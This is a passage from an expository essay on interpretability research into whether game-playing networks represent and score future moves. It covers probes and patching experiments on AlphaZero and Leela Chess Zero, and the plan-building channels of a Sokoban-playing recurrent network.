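McGrath and colleagues compared these scores with those of the same probes trained on the two usual baselines, the raw input and the untrained network with random weights. Even random layers turn the 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 new combinations, some of which might help a linear probe by luck. The input already contains all the information about the position, so the network can't add any, but training can make a concept easier for a probe to read.

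Control probes trained to predict random numbers failed everywhere, as expected. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022), a study of an AlphaZero network for the board game Hex, uses a similar control to measure *selectivity*, which is probe accuracy on the concept minus probe accuracy on a random control task. Accuracies of 90% and 60%, for example, would give a selectivity of 30 points.

### When and where the concepts appear

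McGrath and colleagues' longer 2021 version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that a probe could barely predict Stockfish's total score from AlphaZero's activations early in training, but its accuracy began to climb after 16,000 steps. After ten blocks, $r^2$ exceeded 0.75 by 64,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000 steps. Probe accuracy for many other concepts started to rise at around 32,000 steps. In the trained network, accuracy for these concepts typically increased over the first ten blocks and then stayed flat. A second training run gave similar results.

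AlphaZero's play changed over the same period. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the total probability the policy gave to four standard replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20% to 80%. Kramnik, who had not yet seen the other results, compared games between successive copies. He found that the copy from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, and that the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety. The shared timing makes it plausible that the policy uses these concepts, but a network improving at everything would also show both changes together.

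In the fully trained network, probes for threats and for the balance of material did best in early blocks and much worse in later ones. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers either discard this information after using it or store it in a form that a linear probe can't read. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* found a similar decline in a 270-million-parameter chess transformer, where accuracy fell from up to 85% in early layers to between 50% and 65% in deeper ones. Human concepts therefore seem to be worst at describing the layers closest to the choice of move. If the network compares possible futures in those layers, it may use concepts that no one has thought to probe for.

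### Do these concepts describe a future?

King safety and total score describe the current position. In terms of the five conditions, a probe for either could find part of a score, but not a future that the score applies to. Two of the results come closer to evidence of look-ahead.

One of the concepts is whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move. The probe's accuracy for this concept rose throughout the network, and McGrath and colleagues concluded that the network had learned to look at least one move ahead. This is some evidence for the first condition, because the concept involves a future move. But the label records only whether the position allows such a mate, without identifying the move. A network could recognise the danger from the pieces around the king without representing the position after the mate.

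The other result comes from the positions where the probe made its largest errors in predicting Stockfish's total score. In 12 of these positions, the predicted score was better for White than Stockfish's, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore a pending capture because its search follows exchanges to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange and rely on the value head, so McGrath and colleagues argue that the network has to include some minimal look-ahead. That explains why a value estimate would take the capture into account, but the network could do this with a feature for "the queen is under attack", which is again a fact about the present board.

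### What predicts the value head's output

McGrath and colleagues also asked which concepts go with a high value estimate. They fitted

$$\hat v = \tanh\bigl(w^{\top}c + b\bigr)$$

to the output of the value head. The inputs $c$ are concept values that an ordinary program computes from the board, so this regression doesn't use the network's internal activations at all. The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1.

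When the only inputs were differences in piece counts, the weights converged after 128,000 steps towards the values that beginners learn, in which a knight or bishop is worth about three pawns and a queen nine. If a pawn had a weight of 0.1, for example, being a knight ahead would give a value of 0.29 and being a queen ahead 0.72.

They then used six of Stockfish's broader terms, rescaled to make their weights comparable, and averaged the results over three training runs. The weights for material and space (control of territory) were the first to differ significantly from zero, at 2,000 training steps. Those for king safety, threats and mobility did so after 8,000 steps, but grew substantially only from 32,000. The weight for the sixth term, imbalance, stayed close to zero apart from a small, brief rise.

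These regression weights show what the value estimate correlates with, which may differ from what the network computes it from. The side with more pieces usually wins, so material would get a positive weight even if the network never added up the pieces. The weights also don't identify the criterion the network uses to score positions. The value head learned to predict results, but material would also get a large weight if the network scored positions purely by captured pieces. The regression covers only the value head, whose output the policy head doesn't receive.

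### Concepts from preferred and rejected lines

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that motivate a plan. They call a concept *static* if it is found in a single position and *dynamic* if it is found in a sequence of positions. They wanted concepts that humans might not know, so they had no labels to train a probe on and used AlphaZero's tree search for contrast instead.

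From a starting position, the search produces a preferred line of play and other lines with lower values or fewer visits. The researchers took the network's activations for the positions along a preferred line, $z_t^{+}$, and along a rejected one, $z_t^{-}$. They then looked for the sparsest vector $v$ that separates the two at every step:

$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v^{\top}z_t^{+} \ge v^{\top}z_t^{-} \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

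The product $v^{\top}z$ measures how strongly a position shows the concept. If it were 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1 along the preferred line and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 along the rejected one, the vector would pass because the preferred line scores higher at every step. In practice, the inequality needs a margin, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added rejected lines that branch off a move or more later, which rules out more of the vectors that satisfy the inequality by accident.

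To check the method, they applied it to static concepts with known labels, and they report that it found high-quality vectors from little data.

Without labels, the method produced mostly useless vectors, so the researchers filtered them. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each vector, they collected *prototypes*, other positions where the search's preferred line also shows more of the concept at every step. They then took an early copy of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final network on fewer than 20% of the prototypes. They trained this copy to match the final network's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This teachability filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

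A novelty filter then removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors. It kept a vector only if patterns in AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it more accurately than patterns in human games could. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would pass both filters.

Testing teachability also helps address the worry that the vector merely tracks who is winning. A general value estimate would satisfy most of the inequalities, because positions on preferred lines should usually have higher values. But it would satisfy them in nearly every position, so the early copy should learn no more from its prototypes than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. For the concepts that Schut and colleagues plotted, the early copy learned considerably more from the prototypes.

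In one puzzle built from a surviving concept, a grandmaster developed White's bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero's line puts the bishop on g5 first, provokes Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreats to e3. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, and the sacrifice works because the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king. Without that advance, White would be lost. Material has a positive weight in the value regression, but here the search chose a line that gives up nine points of material for six.

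### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked through puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. No one told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

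| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-puzzle gains and losses that fit these totals give a standard error of at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The improvement is probably still real, but much less certain than the published error implies.

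It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero lines, so they may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this and call the study a proof of concept, although they think players at this level are less susceptible to such priming.

Even if the grandmasters did learn the specific concepts, this wouldn't show how the network chooses a move. Dynamic concepts separate better continuations from worse ones, but that doesn't show that they meet the second and third conditions. The search generated and ranked both lines, and the activations came from positions along those lines. When the network processed the third position of a line, that position was its input. The network didn't have to represent it while choosing a move in the starting position.

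Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek used chess concepts to steer a Leela network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), showing that such concepts can influence a network's choice. But this steering doesn't tie a concept to a particular line of play. Amplifying "Black's king is weak" may make the network respond as if the king were weak now.

### How to tie a concept to a future

A better experiment could use the bishop puzzle. The network would receive only the starting position, before Black's pawn has moved. Researchers would train probes on the activations from that single pass to predict how exposed Black's king will be at the end of the g5 line and, separately, at the end of the e3 line. The king's present safety is the same for both, so it cannot explain a difference between the predictions.

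The experiment would need thousands of such positions, because a probe could succeed just by learning that bishop moves to g5 usually provoke weaknesses. For the same reason, the probe would have to outperform one trained on the raw input and another given only the current king safety and the candidate move. Pairs of positions in which a distant piece changes how the line ends would be especially useful.

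If the probes passed, the researchers would overwrite the predicted exposure for the g5 line with the value from a similar position where that line leaves the king safe. They would also check, with a probe for future moves, that the network still represents the line. If the probability of g5 then fell, the network would be using the concept to score that future. If the network compares the two lines, swapping their predicted exposures should shift the policy from g5 towards e3. A random change of the same size should have much less effect. A network that had only stored the continuation would keep choosing g5.

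Editing the board to change one concept usually changes others, a problem that intervening inside the network avoids. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen pinned to its king, which can't move out of danger without exposing the king to check. They also warn that artificial activations may push a network into states it never normally enters, which is a reason to copy the replacement values from real positions. DeepMind hasn't released AlphaZero's weights, so outside researchers have to run this test on another network, such as Leela, for which Jenner and colleagues have already built probes for future moves.

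## Future moves inside Leela Chess Zero and whether a score is attached to them

The best evidence of learned look-ahead also comes from Leela. Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, which they ran with only its policy head and no tree search. They tested whether the network represents the move it will make after its next one, and whether its choice of the next move depends on that representation.

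Each player's turn counts as one move. In the knight sacrifice, knight to g6 is the first move, Black's capture is the second and rook to h4 is the third.

### Finding puzzles that need look-ahead

A strong player can choose many moves without calculating, so a random sample of positions might contain little look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning line of at least three moves. They removed every puzzle in which a tiny network (390,000 parameters) gave any of the player's moves a probability above 10%. Of the rest, they kept those where Leela gave each of the player's moves at least 50%. They also required the tiny network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was a single future to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

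The filter favours sacrifices. In 83% of the surviving puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects are generally much weaker in the other 17%. In an online post about his work with colleagues, Erik Jenner adds that the mechanisms seem much rarer in random positions, though this is only an impression.

The tiny network also helped choose the altered boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, a program tried a few hundred small changes, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. It kept a change only if Leela's probability for the winning move fell below 10% while the tiny network's preference for that move barely dropped. The altered boards therefore spoil the winning line in ways that a weak player overlooks.

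### The square where the third move lands

The researchers overwrote the activations for only one square at one layer. They measured how much this reduced the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the winning first move.

Overwriting the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Overwriting the most damaging of the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. This comparison overstates the typical effect of the other squares, because it uses the most damaging of 61 in each puzzle.

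In the knight position, the altered square was h6. Overwriting did the most damage at h6 in the early layers, at h4 in the middle layers, and at g6, where the knight lands, in the final layers. A piece on h6 would stand between a rook on h4 and the black king, so the alteration presumably leaves the rook move possible but prevents the mate, and by the middle layers h4 holds information that depends on whether the mate works.

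The information the patch removes need not be a score. Leela no longer favours the sacrifice on the altered board, so it may not represent rook to h4 there at all, in which case the patch would delete the move along with any evaluation of it. The result supports the claim that Leela represents a future that affects its choice, but it can't show that Leela compares lines because it involves only one.

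Overwriting the second move's square had little effect, which seems odd for look-ahead, since calculating in chess largely means working out replies. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious to matter, or that suppressing the opponent's best reply doesn't make the first move worse. The second suggestion fits an evaluator well, because ignoring the best reply makes the first move look better, and the experiment was designed to detect drops. But a stored continuation that skips obvious replies would give the same null result.

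The information also has to get from h4 to g6. When the researchers patched the network's 360 attention heads one at a time, L12H12 (layer 12, head 12) stood out. Each head has 4,096 attention entries, one for every pair of squares, which set how much information moves between them. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest entry in L12H12 was the one that moves information from the third move's target to the first move's target. Setting this entry to zero cut the log odds by more than 1.5 (for example, from a probability of 50% to 18%) in over 10% of puzzles. Across the dataset, this lowered the log odds much more than zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together. In puzzles where the reply lands on a different square, the other entries mattered more, so the head seems to carry this information mainly after sacrifices.

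Jenner and colleagues describe the attention head as moving information "backward in time". Their experiment traces where the information moves but doesn't identify its content, which could be a future move ("rook to h4 follows") or an evaluation ("this line wins").

### Hiding what the third move would do

The experiment closest to evaluation used *piece-movement heads*, attention heads whose patterns resemble the legal moves of one type of piece. The researchers inspected patterns by hand and found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They guessed that if the third move will put a rook on h4, the rook heads help work out what the rook would do there.

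To test this, they zeroed every attention entry carrying information out of the third move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece making that move. They left intact the entry linking the target to the square the piece comes from, so the network could still represent the move itself. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the same square in the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

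This is good evidence that the network represents more than the move itself. The damage depends on which piece will arrive, and in a puzzle like the knight sacrifice the rook isn't on h4 yet, so the blocked information probably concerns what a piece would do from a square it hasn't reached.

Jenner and colleagues illustrate this ablation with the mate on h4, which it should prevent the network from noticing. But they ran the experiment only on puzzles longer than three moves, so that there would be consequences left to analyse. The third move therefore never gave mate in these puzzles, and the ablation presumably hid checks, threats and captures instead.

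The ablation shows that the network uses consequences of a future move, but not whether it turns them into a score. Scoring the line would require information about what the rook will attack, but a memorised tactic might require it too, for example to check that the rook attacks the king. This information is not itself a score. "The rook attacks h8" describes a future position, whereas a score of 0.99 could stand equally well for a mate or a won queen.

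### Reading the move out of the network

The researchers also trained a probe to name the third move from the network's activations on the starting position. The probe takes the first move's target square $t_1$ and looks for the square that goes with it:

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \operatorname{softmax}_y\left(h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c\right)$$

Here $h_y$ holds the activations on square $y$, and $U$, $V$ and $c$ are learned. The form copies how an attention head such as L12H12 matches two squares. After layer 12, the probe picked the right target square in 92% of test puzzles, compared with 15% for the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. Sandmann and colleagues later got 90% on puzzles the network solves and up to 79% on those it gets wrong.

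The probe estimates how likely each square is to be the third move's target, but it does not measure how good that move would be.

The probe also provides little evidence about whether the network uses the information it decodes. In *38.3*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Filan asked Jenner what happens when the probe's direction is removed from the activations. Jenner replied that this often hurts the network's play, but that random changes can have similarly large effects. The team had no result showing that adding a direction made the network choose a different move. The causal evidence therefore comes from the patching and ablation experiments.

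In the same interview, Jenner described two algorithms that would fit all of these results. The network might start from an attractive future move, such as a mate, and look for a first move that prepares it. Or it might take each possible first move, find good follow-ups and use them to evaluate that move. Only the second algorithm clearly compares alternatives by score. The paper does not test whether Leela compares lines, and lists this as a limitation. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes does, but his evidence is anecdotal.

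### Longer lines and second lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to the same network and addressed both gaps by studying longer and alternative lines. Cruz also counts both sides' moves, so the seventh move is the player's fourth.

The look-ahead barely reaches the seventh move. On 2,200 puzzles with seven-move lines, overwriting the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better than one on a random network. The evidence for the fifth move was stronger, but how strong depended on the kind of position.

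Cruz sorted puzzles by where each move lands, giving each new square the next number. The knight sacrifice is a "112" puzzle because Black captures on the knight's square and the rook then moves to a different one. A "11223" puzzle repeats this pattern one step later, and in these puzzles the fifth move's square mattered a lot. It mattered less in "11234" puzzles, where the opponent's second reply lands on a new square, and hardly at all in "11233" puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the square the opponent has just moved to. The same order held for third moves and roughly for seventh moves. One general mechanism seems to work at several depths, rather than a separate rule for each.

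The mechanism also depends on how the line ends. L12H12 was active mainly in lines that end in mate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, was more active in lines that don't. A shared score would have to put mates and material gains on the same scale. Such a score could still exist before the routes through the two heads split or after they meet, but Cruz's results give no evidence of one.

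To study alternatives, Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela split its probability between two lines, A and B. Leela had to give at least 30% to each first move and at least 70% to each later move, given the moves before it. The best line couldn't end in mate, and the player's moves had to land on four different squares. Only about 600 of Lichess's 4 million puzzles qualified, and the plotted results come from groups of 36, 111, 49 and 71.

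Overwriting the square of B's first move made Leela favour A, as expected. Overwriting the square of B's third move often did too, and the same held with A and B swapped. So Leela seems to represent future moves in both lines and use them to choose its move. The effects were small and varied between groups, but they support Cruz's claim that the network considers more than one line.

They don't show that it ranks them. The policy head gives each move a raw output, called a *logit* and written $\ell$ below, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. When two moves hold nearly all the probability,

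$$\ln\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} \approx \ell_A - \ell_B$$

If a patch lowers $\ell_B$ by 1 and leaves $\ell_A$ unchanged, A's log odds rise by 1, which would take its probability from 50% to 73%. This would happen even in a network that stored two continuations and never related one to the other. Leela would rank the lines by score only if each logit depended on how good the end of its line is. Cruz's patches replaced the entire activation on a square, so they can't isolate that dependence.

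Other results suggest that the network processes the lines mostly in parallel. In Cruz's two-line puzzles, L12H12 carried information from the third move to the first within each line, but little between lines. It did carry some between lines in a few handmade positions with two different mates. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* reports something similar for the newer network BT4. The sets of 100 internal features that mattered most for each of the top two moves overlapped by about 7%. In positions where BT4 was confident, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by 67% on average, and those for the other move by less than 2%.

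A network can process lines of play in parallel and still score each one. The action-value network of Ruoss and colleagues scores each move in a separate pass, and the scores are compared afterwards. If Leela compares lines at all, it probably does so mostly at the output.

Jenner told Filan about a small unpublished test that gets closer to a comparison. In a few positions with two ways to start a mating attack, the team intervened on one of the starting moves, and the network's evaluation stayed high. When they intervened on both, the evaluation fell by more than expected from the separate effects. Jenner likened this to a logical "or", or to taking a maximum.

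An "or" needs only a yes or no for each line, whereas a maximum needs a number. A test with two mates can't distinguish them because both mates are worth a full win. If one line were worth 0.9 and the other 0.6, blocking the better one should lower a maximum to 0.6, a value an "or" couldn't produce. The test also measured the network's evaluation, not its choice of move.

### Do multi-move patterns explain the results?

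A critic in the comments on Jenner's post argued that none of this requires look-ahead, because Leela could have learned *multi-move patterns*. On this view, the network first learns that knight to g6 is often right when Black's king is in the corner, White covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. Later it learns the exceptions, such as when a black knight on g2 guards h4, or a bishop on d2 can retreat to h6 and block the check.

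A pattern-matching network also needs information about h4, so overwriting h4 would ruin its choice in the same way. The difference between it and a network that looks ahead would show only in unfamiliar positions. If no training game had contained the bishop's block, the pattern matcher would still play the sacrifice, whereas a network that followed the line to its end would find that the rook doesn't give mate.

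The critic later tested Leela on composed chess problems, which differ much from positions in ordinary games. Of 193,704 problems from a German chess problem society, 1,895 had normal rules, a verified solution and exactly one winning move. Leela's policy head found the first move in slightly over half of these. If it had done so by looking ahead to the mate, longer mates should have been harder, and the value head should have given White a near-certain win.

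Leela found the first move more often in longer mates. The value head estimated White's winning chances at around 40% when Leela found the first move, regardless of the mate's length, and around 30% when it didn't. When White was far behind in material, the estimate dropped to roughly zero, even where the policy had picked the winning move.

Jenner replied that these problems are probably so hard that many of the correct first moves were lucky. His team had tried to exclude luck by discarding puzzles that a much weaker network could solve. He also thought it quite plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

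The reply explains the result on length fairly well. Composers give short mates surprising first moves, as the critic also suggested, and the test required only a correct first move. When Miłosz and colleagues required every step of a forced mate, BT4's success fell steeply with length. The low winning chances are harder to explain. If Leela had represented and scored those mates, and the value head had access to the scores, the winning chances should have been far higher. Luck can explain this only if Leela usually hadn't represented the mate. The critic accepted that the results also fit a mixture, in which patterns account for most of the success and look-ahead helps occasionally.

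In the comments on his post, Jenner questioned whether patterns and look-ahead are separate. A network could learn the knight sacrifice for those exact squares, or in a form that also covers the mirror image. More broadly, it could learn that a pawn on h7 can't really protect g6 because capturing there would expose the king. Further generalisations lead gradually from memorised positions to a general algorithm, and he guessed that Leela sits somewhere in the middle. His main evidence was that the same attention heads work across a wide range of positions. The recurring patterns Cruz found support this, although Cruz also says that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

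The two sides are closer than they sound, because a recogniser that represents the rook's arrival on h4, and needs that representation to choose the knight move, already has look-ahead in the sense that a represented future affects its choice. They disagree about how the network identifies the line as good. It may have learned a set of conditions under which the sacrifice tends to work, or it may compute where the line ends and evaluate the result.

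The critic proposed a thought experiment to test this. A network learns to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced mate, but one tactic appears only in the move examples. The network should still recognise mates that use this tactic if it follows its own moves to the end, but miss them if it only matches patterns. Jenner thought the outcome would depend on how broad the tactic was and how much computation the two outputs shared. The concern about shared computation is fair, since a shared trunk might carry "mate" from one output to the other without the network following any line.

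Jenner doubts that Leela contains a compact representation of its objective, and says the results couldn't show whether it is "trying" to win or pursuing something that usually coincides with winning.

### An experiment that would find a score

The patches in these studies changed a line and its result together. A test for a score would have to keep the represented line fixed and change only how good the final position is, as in the king-exposure test for the bishop puzzle.

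*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes an intervention that comes close to showing a score attached to a future move. In one position, White's queen can capture on h7 with mate, and BT4 gave this move a probability of 28.75%. One of the network's features marks squares that an enemy rook guards along its rank, and it was active on g7 but not on h7. When the researchers copied its activation onto h7, so that the pawn there appeared to have a defender, the probability fell to 9.32%. The capture was still available, and only the network's information about its result had changed. But the capture was a mate in one, and the edited feature described the current board.

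To test a longer line, the researchers could build several versions of the knight position in which the same three moves remain the natural continuation. In one version, the rook gives mate. In another, the king escapes but White wins the knight back, and in a third, White loses the knight and gets nothing for it. The researchers would keep only the sets in which Jenner and colleagues' probe predicts rook to h4 with equal confidence in every version. A conventional engine would then score the final positions.

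With thousands of such sets from many tactics, researchers could train a second probe to predict the engine's score from the starting position's activations on the third move's target square. A pattern matcher might pass this test too, since an escape square for the king is visible on the board. The training data should therefore leave out a whole kind of ending. If a probe trained on lines that win or lose material also ranks mates correctly, the network probably puts different endings on a common scale.

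The probe could also succeed by reading the value of the current position. BT4's last layer contains features that activate across the whole board when the predicted value is above 0.8 or below −0.8. Two-line positions like Cruz's would help rule this out, since the probe would have to give each line its own score.

The researchers would then overwrite only the line's score. A pattern matcher might react to a signal taken from the same tactic, but it shouldn't respond properly to one from an unrelated tactic. If the network uses a common score, a "winning" signal from a trapped queen should also make the knight sacrifice more likely.

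Raising the score of a line the network ranks low would be more convincing than lowering the score of the line it ranks highest, since almost any damage can make a good move less likely. In a position with two lines, A and B, researchers should check the logits as well as the probabilities. If raising B's score raises $\ell_B$ and leaves $\ell_A$ unchanged, the softmax compares the lines. If $\ell_A$ also falls, the network compares them before the output.

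## How a Sokoban network extends, prunes and chooses between plans

Researchers know where Leela stores some of its future moves, but not how it builds a line of play or chooses between two. They have traced both processes to particular weights in a much smaller network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban. The same work led to the unusually strong claim that this network contains a learned value function and is a mesa-optimizer.

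In Sokoban, the player walks through a walled grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and the level may become impossible. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 board. The game suits this question because one careless push can make a level unsolvable long before the problem shows, and because a plan for a box is a route across the board.

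### A planner without a built-in model

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez et al., 2019) introduced the network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (*DRC*). It has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. A *channel* is one of those numbers taken across all the squares, in effect a map of the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each pass is a *tick*. Each time a layer runs, it updates every square mainly from the neighbouring squares, using the same weights everywhere, so detailed information spreads about one square per layer.

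"Model-free" means that the designers gave the network no simulator of the game and no search program. The network could still learn a model or a search of its own. It learned from reward alone: 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step. Like Leela, it has a policy head and a value head. Training uses the value estimates to help assess whether a move turned out better than expected.

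Guez and colleagues argued from the network's behaviour that it plans. It rivalled MuZero, which has a search program, and handled more boxes than it had trained on. It also solved more levels when the researchers made it wait before its first move. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, measured a 4.7% gain from six waiting steps. They also found that their own copy of the network sometimes moved in circles before pushing a box. The plan they could read from its activations changed 60% faster during those circles than at other times. Extra time would help a search, but it would also help any other iterative computation.

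### Rewriting the plan

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC of their own, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels, and looked for the plan inside it. For each square, they trained one linear probe to predict the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". Across the whole board, the predicted directions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

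A different kind of probe, trained to predict the agent's action two, five or ten steps ahead, did only slightly better with the network's activations than with the raw board. The network therefore seems to store its plan as a map of directions rather than as an ordered list of moves.

To test whether the map affects what the network does, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the network chose the short route. The researchers then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and its vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long route. They counted the intervention as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

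| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The results for the random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, but the overall difference is clear. The map of directions drives what the network does, often for the rest of the level.

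Writing "never" along the short route erases that route instead of marking it as worse, so this experiment, like the chess patches, can't show whether the plan has a score.

To study how the network evaluates plans, Bush and colleagues relied on watching its plans change. In one level, the network first planned to push a box down a corridor by the obvious short route. The box would have blocked the corridor before the agent could get round to its other side, and within a few ticks the network switched to a longer route that worked. In another level, the network planned to push two boxes to the same target, then switched one of them to a free target.

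Bush and colleagues also changed levels during play. When they added a wall across a planned route, the network found a way round in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the network switched to it in three examples and kept the longer route in two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.

The cases with removed walls are the most informative, because the old route still works and only a comparison of the two routes gives a reason to take the new one. The network passed this test only some of the time, on a few hand-built levels.

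### Giving up an immediate reward

Bush and colleagues also built levels where the greedy move is a mistake. One box is next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but permanently blocks the corridor.

The network needed more time to solve levels with longer corridors. Without waiting, it solved at least half of the levels with a two-square corridor, but it needed three waiting steps to solve at least half of those with a 14-square corridor. In a second set of 200 similar levels, it solved none without waiting and the great majority with enough waiting steps.

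The probes suggest that the network changes its plan because two parts of it conflict, a simpler process than weighing a reward of 1 now against a larger total later. With extra time, the agent's planned path grows backwards from the far end of the corridor until it reaches the entrance. There it conflicts with the plan to put a box on that square, and the network plans to push the box out of the way instead.

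The researchers could produce the same correction without the extra time by writing a single direction into the entrance square, indicating that the agent would later step onto it. The network then solved levels that it otherwise failed. The edit contained no information about rewards, so a conflict between two routes is enough to explain why the network passes up the immediate reward, although the network could still compare rewards at some point after the conflict appears.

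### Where the network keeps its routes

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a score directly by training a probe to find the value of each plan, but this failed. They also found that the levels that benefited from waiting were not the ones where A\*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine the most positions. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

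An overlapping team, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), later reached a different conclusion by studying the weights. In *Interpreting learned search*, they inspected all 96 channels of the network that the 2024 team had trained. They found that 59 of these represent parts of routes, and called them *path channels*. One, for example, is active on squares from which the network will push a box down. The team couldn't interpret 21 of the remaining 37 channels, and the other 16 mark things like targets or the immediate next move.

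Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover moves up to about 50 steps ahead. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. It stores the later push in a long-term channel, then moves that push to a short-term channel once the first box has passed.

To check that the path channels hold the plan, the researchers repeatedly replaced the memory in one group of channels with what the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting from a blank state. The channels could still react to the current situation but couldn't build on earlier computation.

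Wiping the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, the team also wiped a random 37 of the path channels, which still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%. Most of the lasting plan is therefore in the path channels, but the 10.5% drop shows that the rest of the network's memory matters too.

### How a route grows and how a wall erases it

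The DRC's weights connect the path channels in a regular way. Write $h_d(x)$ for the activation that stands for "push a box in direction $d$ from square $x$", and $e_d$ for one step in that direction. Leaving out the network's gates and treating its layers as one, each update comes to roughly

$$h_d(x) \leftarrow f\Big(a\,h_d(x) + b\,\big[h_d(x-e_d)+h_d(x+e_d)\big] + T_d(x) - k\sum_{d'\neq d}h_{d'}(x) + s_d(x)\Big)$$

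where $a$, $b$ and $k$ are positive weights and $f$ keeps the result within bounds.

The term with $b$ extends routes in a straight line. If the plan pushes a box right from the square to the left of $x$, the box will arrive at $x$, so a push right from $x$ becomes more active. This makes routes grow forwards from boxes. If the plan pushes a box right from the square to the right of $x$, the box must first reach that square. A push right from $x$ would bring it there, so that push also becomes more active. This makes routes grow backwards from targets. Both kinds of growth start from the input layers, which detect boxes and targets and activate the squares near them.

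$T_d(x)$ does the same for routes that turn a corner. Its weights are smaller, so a route usually continues straight until something stops it. The stopping signal comes from $s_d(x)$, which is negative at walls and just beyond boxes and targets.

Taufeeque and colleagues call these weights a transition model because they encode where a push takes a box. The term is reasonable for a single box, but the weights don't model the whole game. The network handles each box separately and has no unified representation of what the board will look like after several pushes.

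The weights that extend routes also erase them. In one large level, a route grew backwards from a target and reached a square where it could continue straight up or turn left. The upward continuation was stronger, so the route went up until it met a wall, turned left there, and ran into a second wall. The activation on the second wall became strongly negative. The extension weights then carried this negative signal back along the route to the fork, just as they had carried the positive signal outwards. The upward continuation weakened until the left turn was stronger, and the new route connected with one growing from the box.

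Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by forcing the activation on the wall squares to be positive. The network then stopped backing out of the dead end and drew a route straight through the wall. They also searched 512 levels for moments when part of a route lost more than half its activation next to a square with negative activation. Making the neighbouring square's activation positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones. They attributed the lower figure to other uses of negative activation in the short-term channels, such as the competition between directions.

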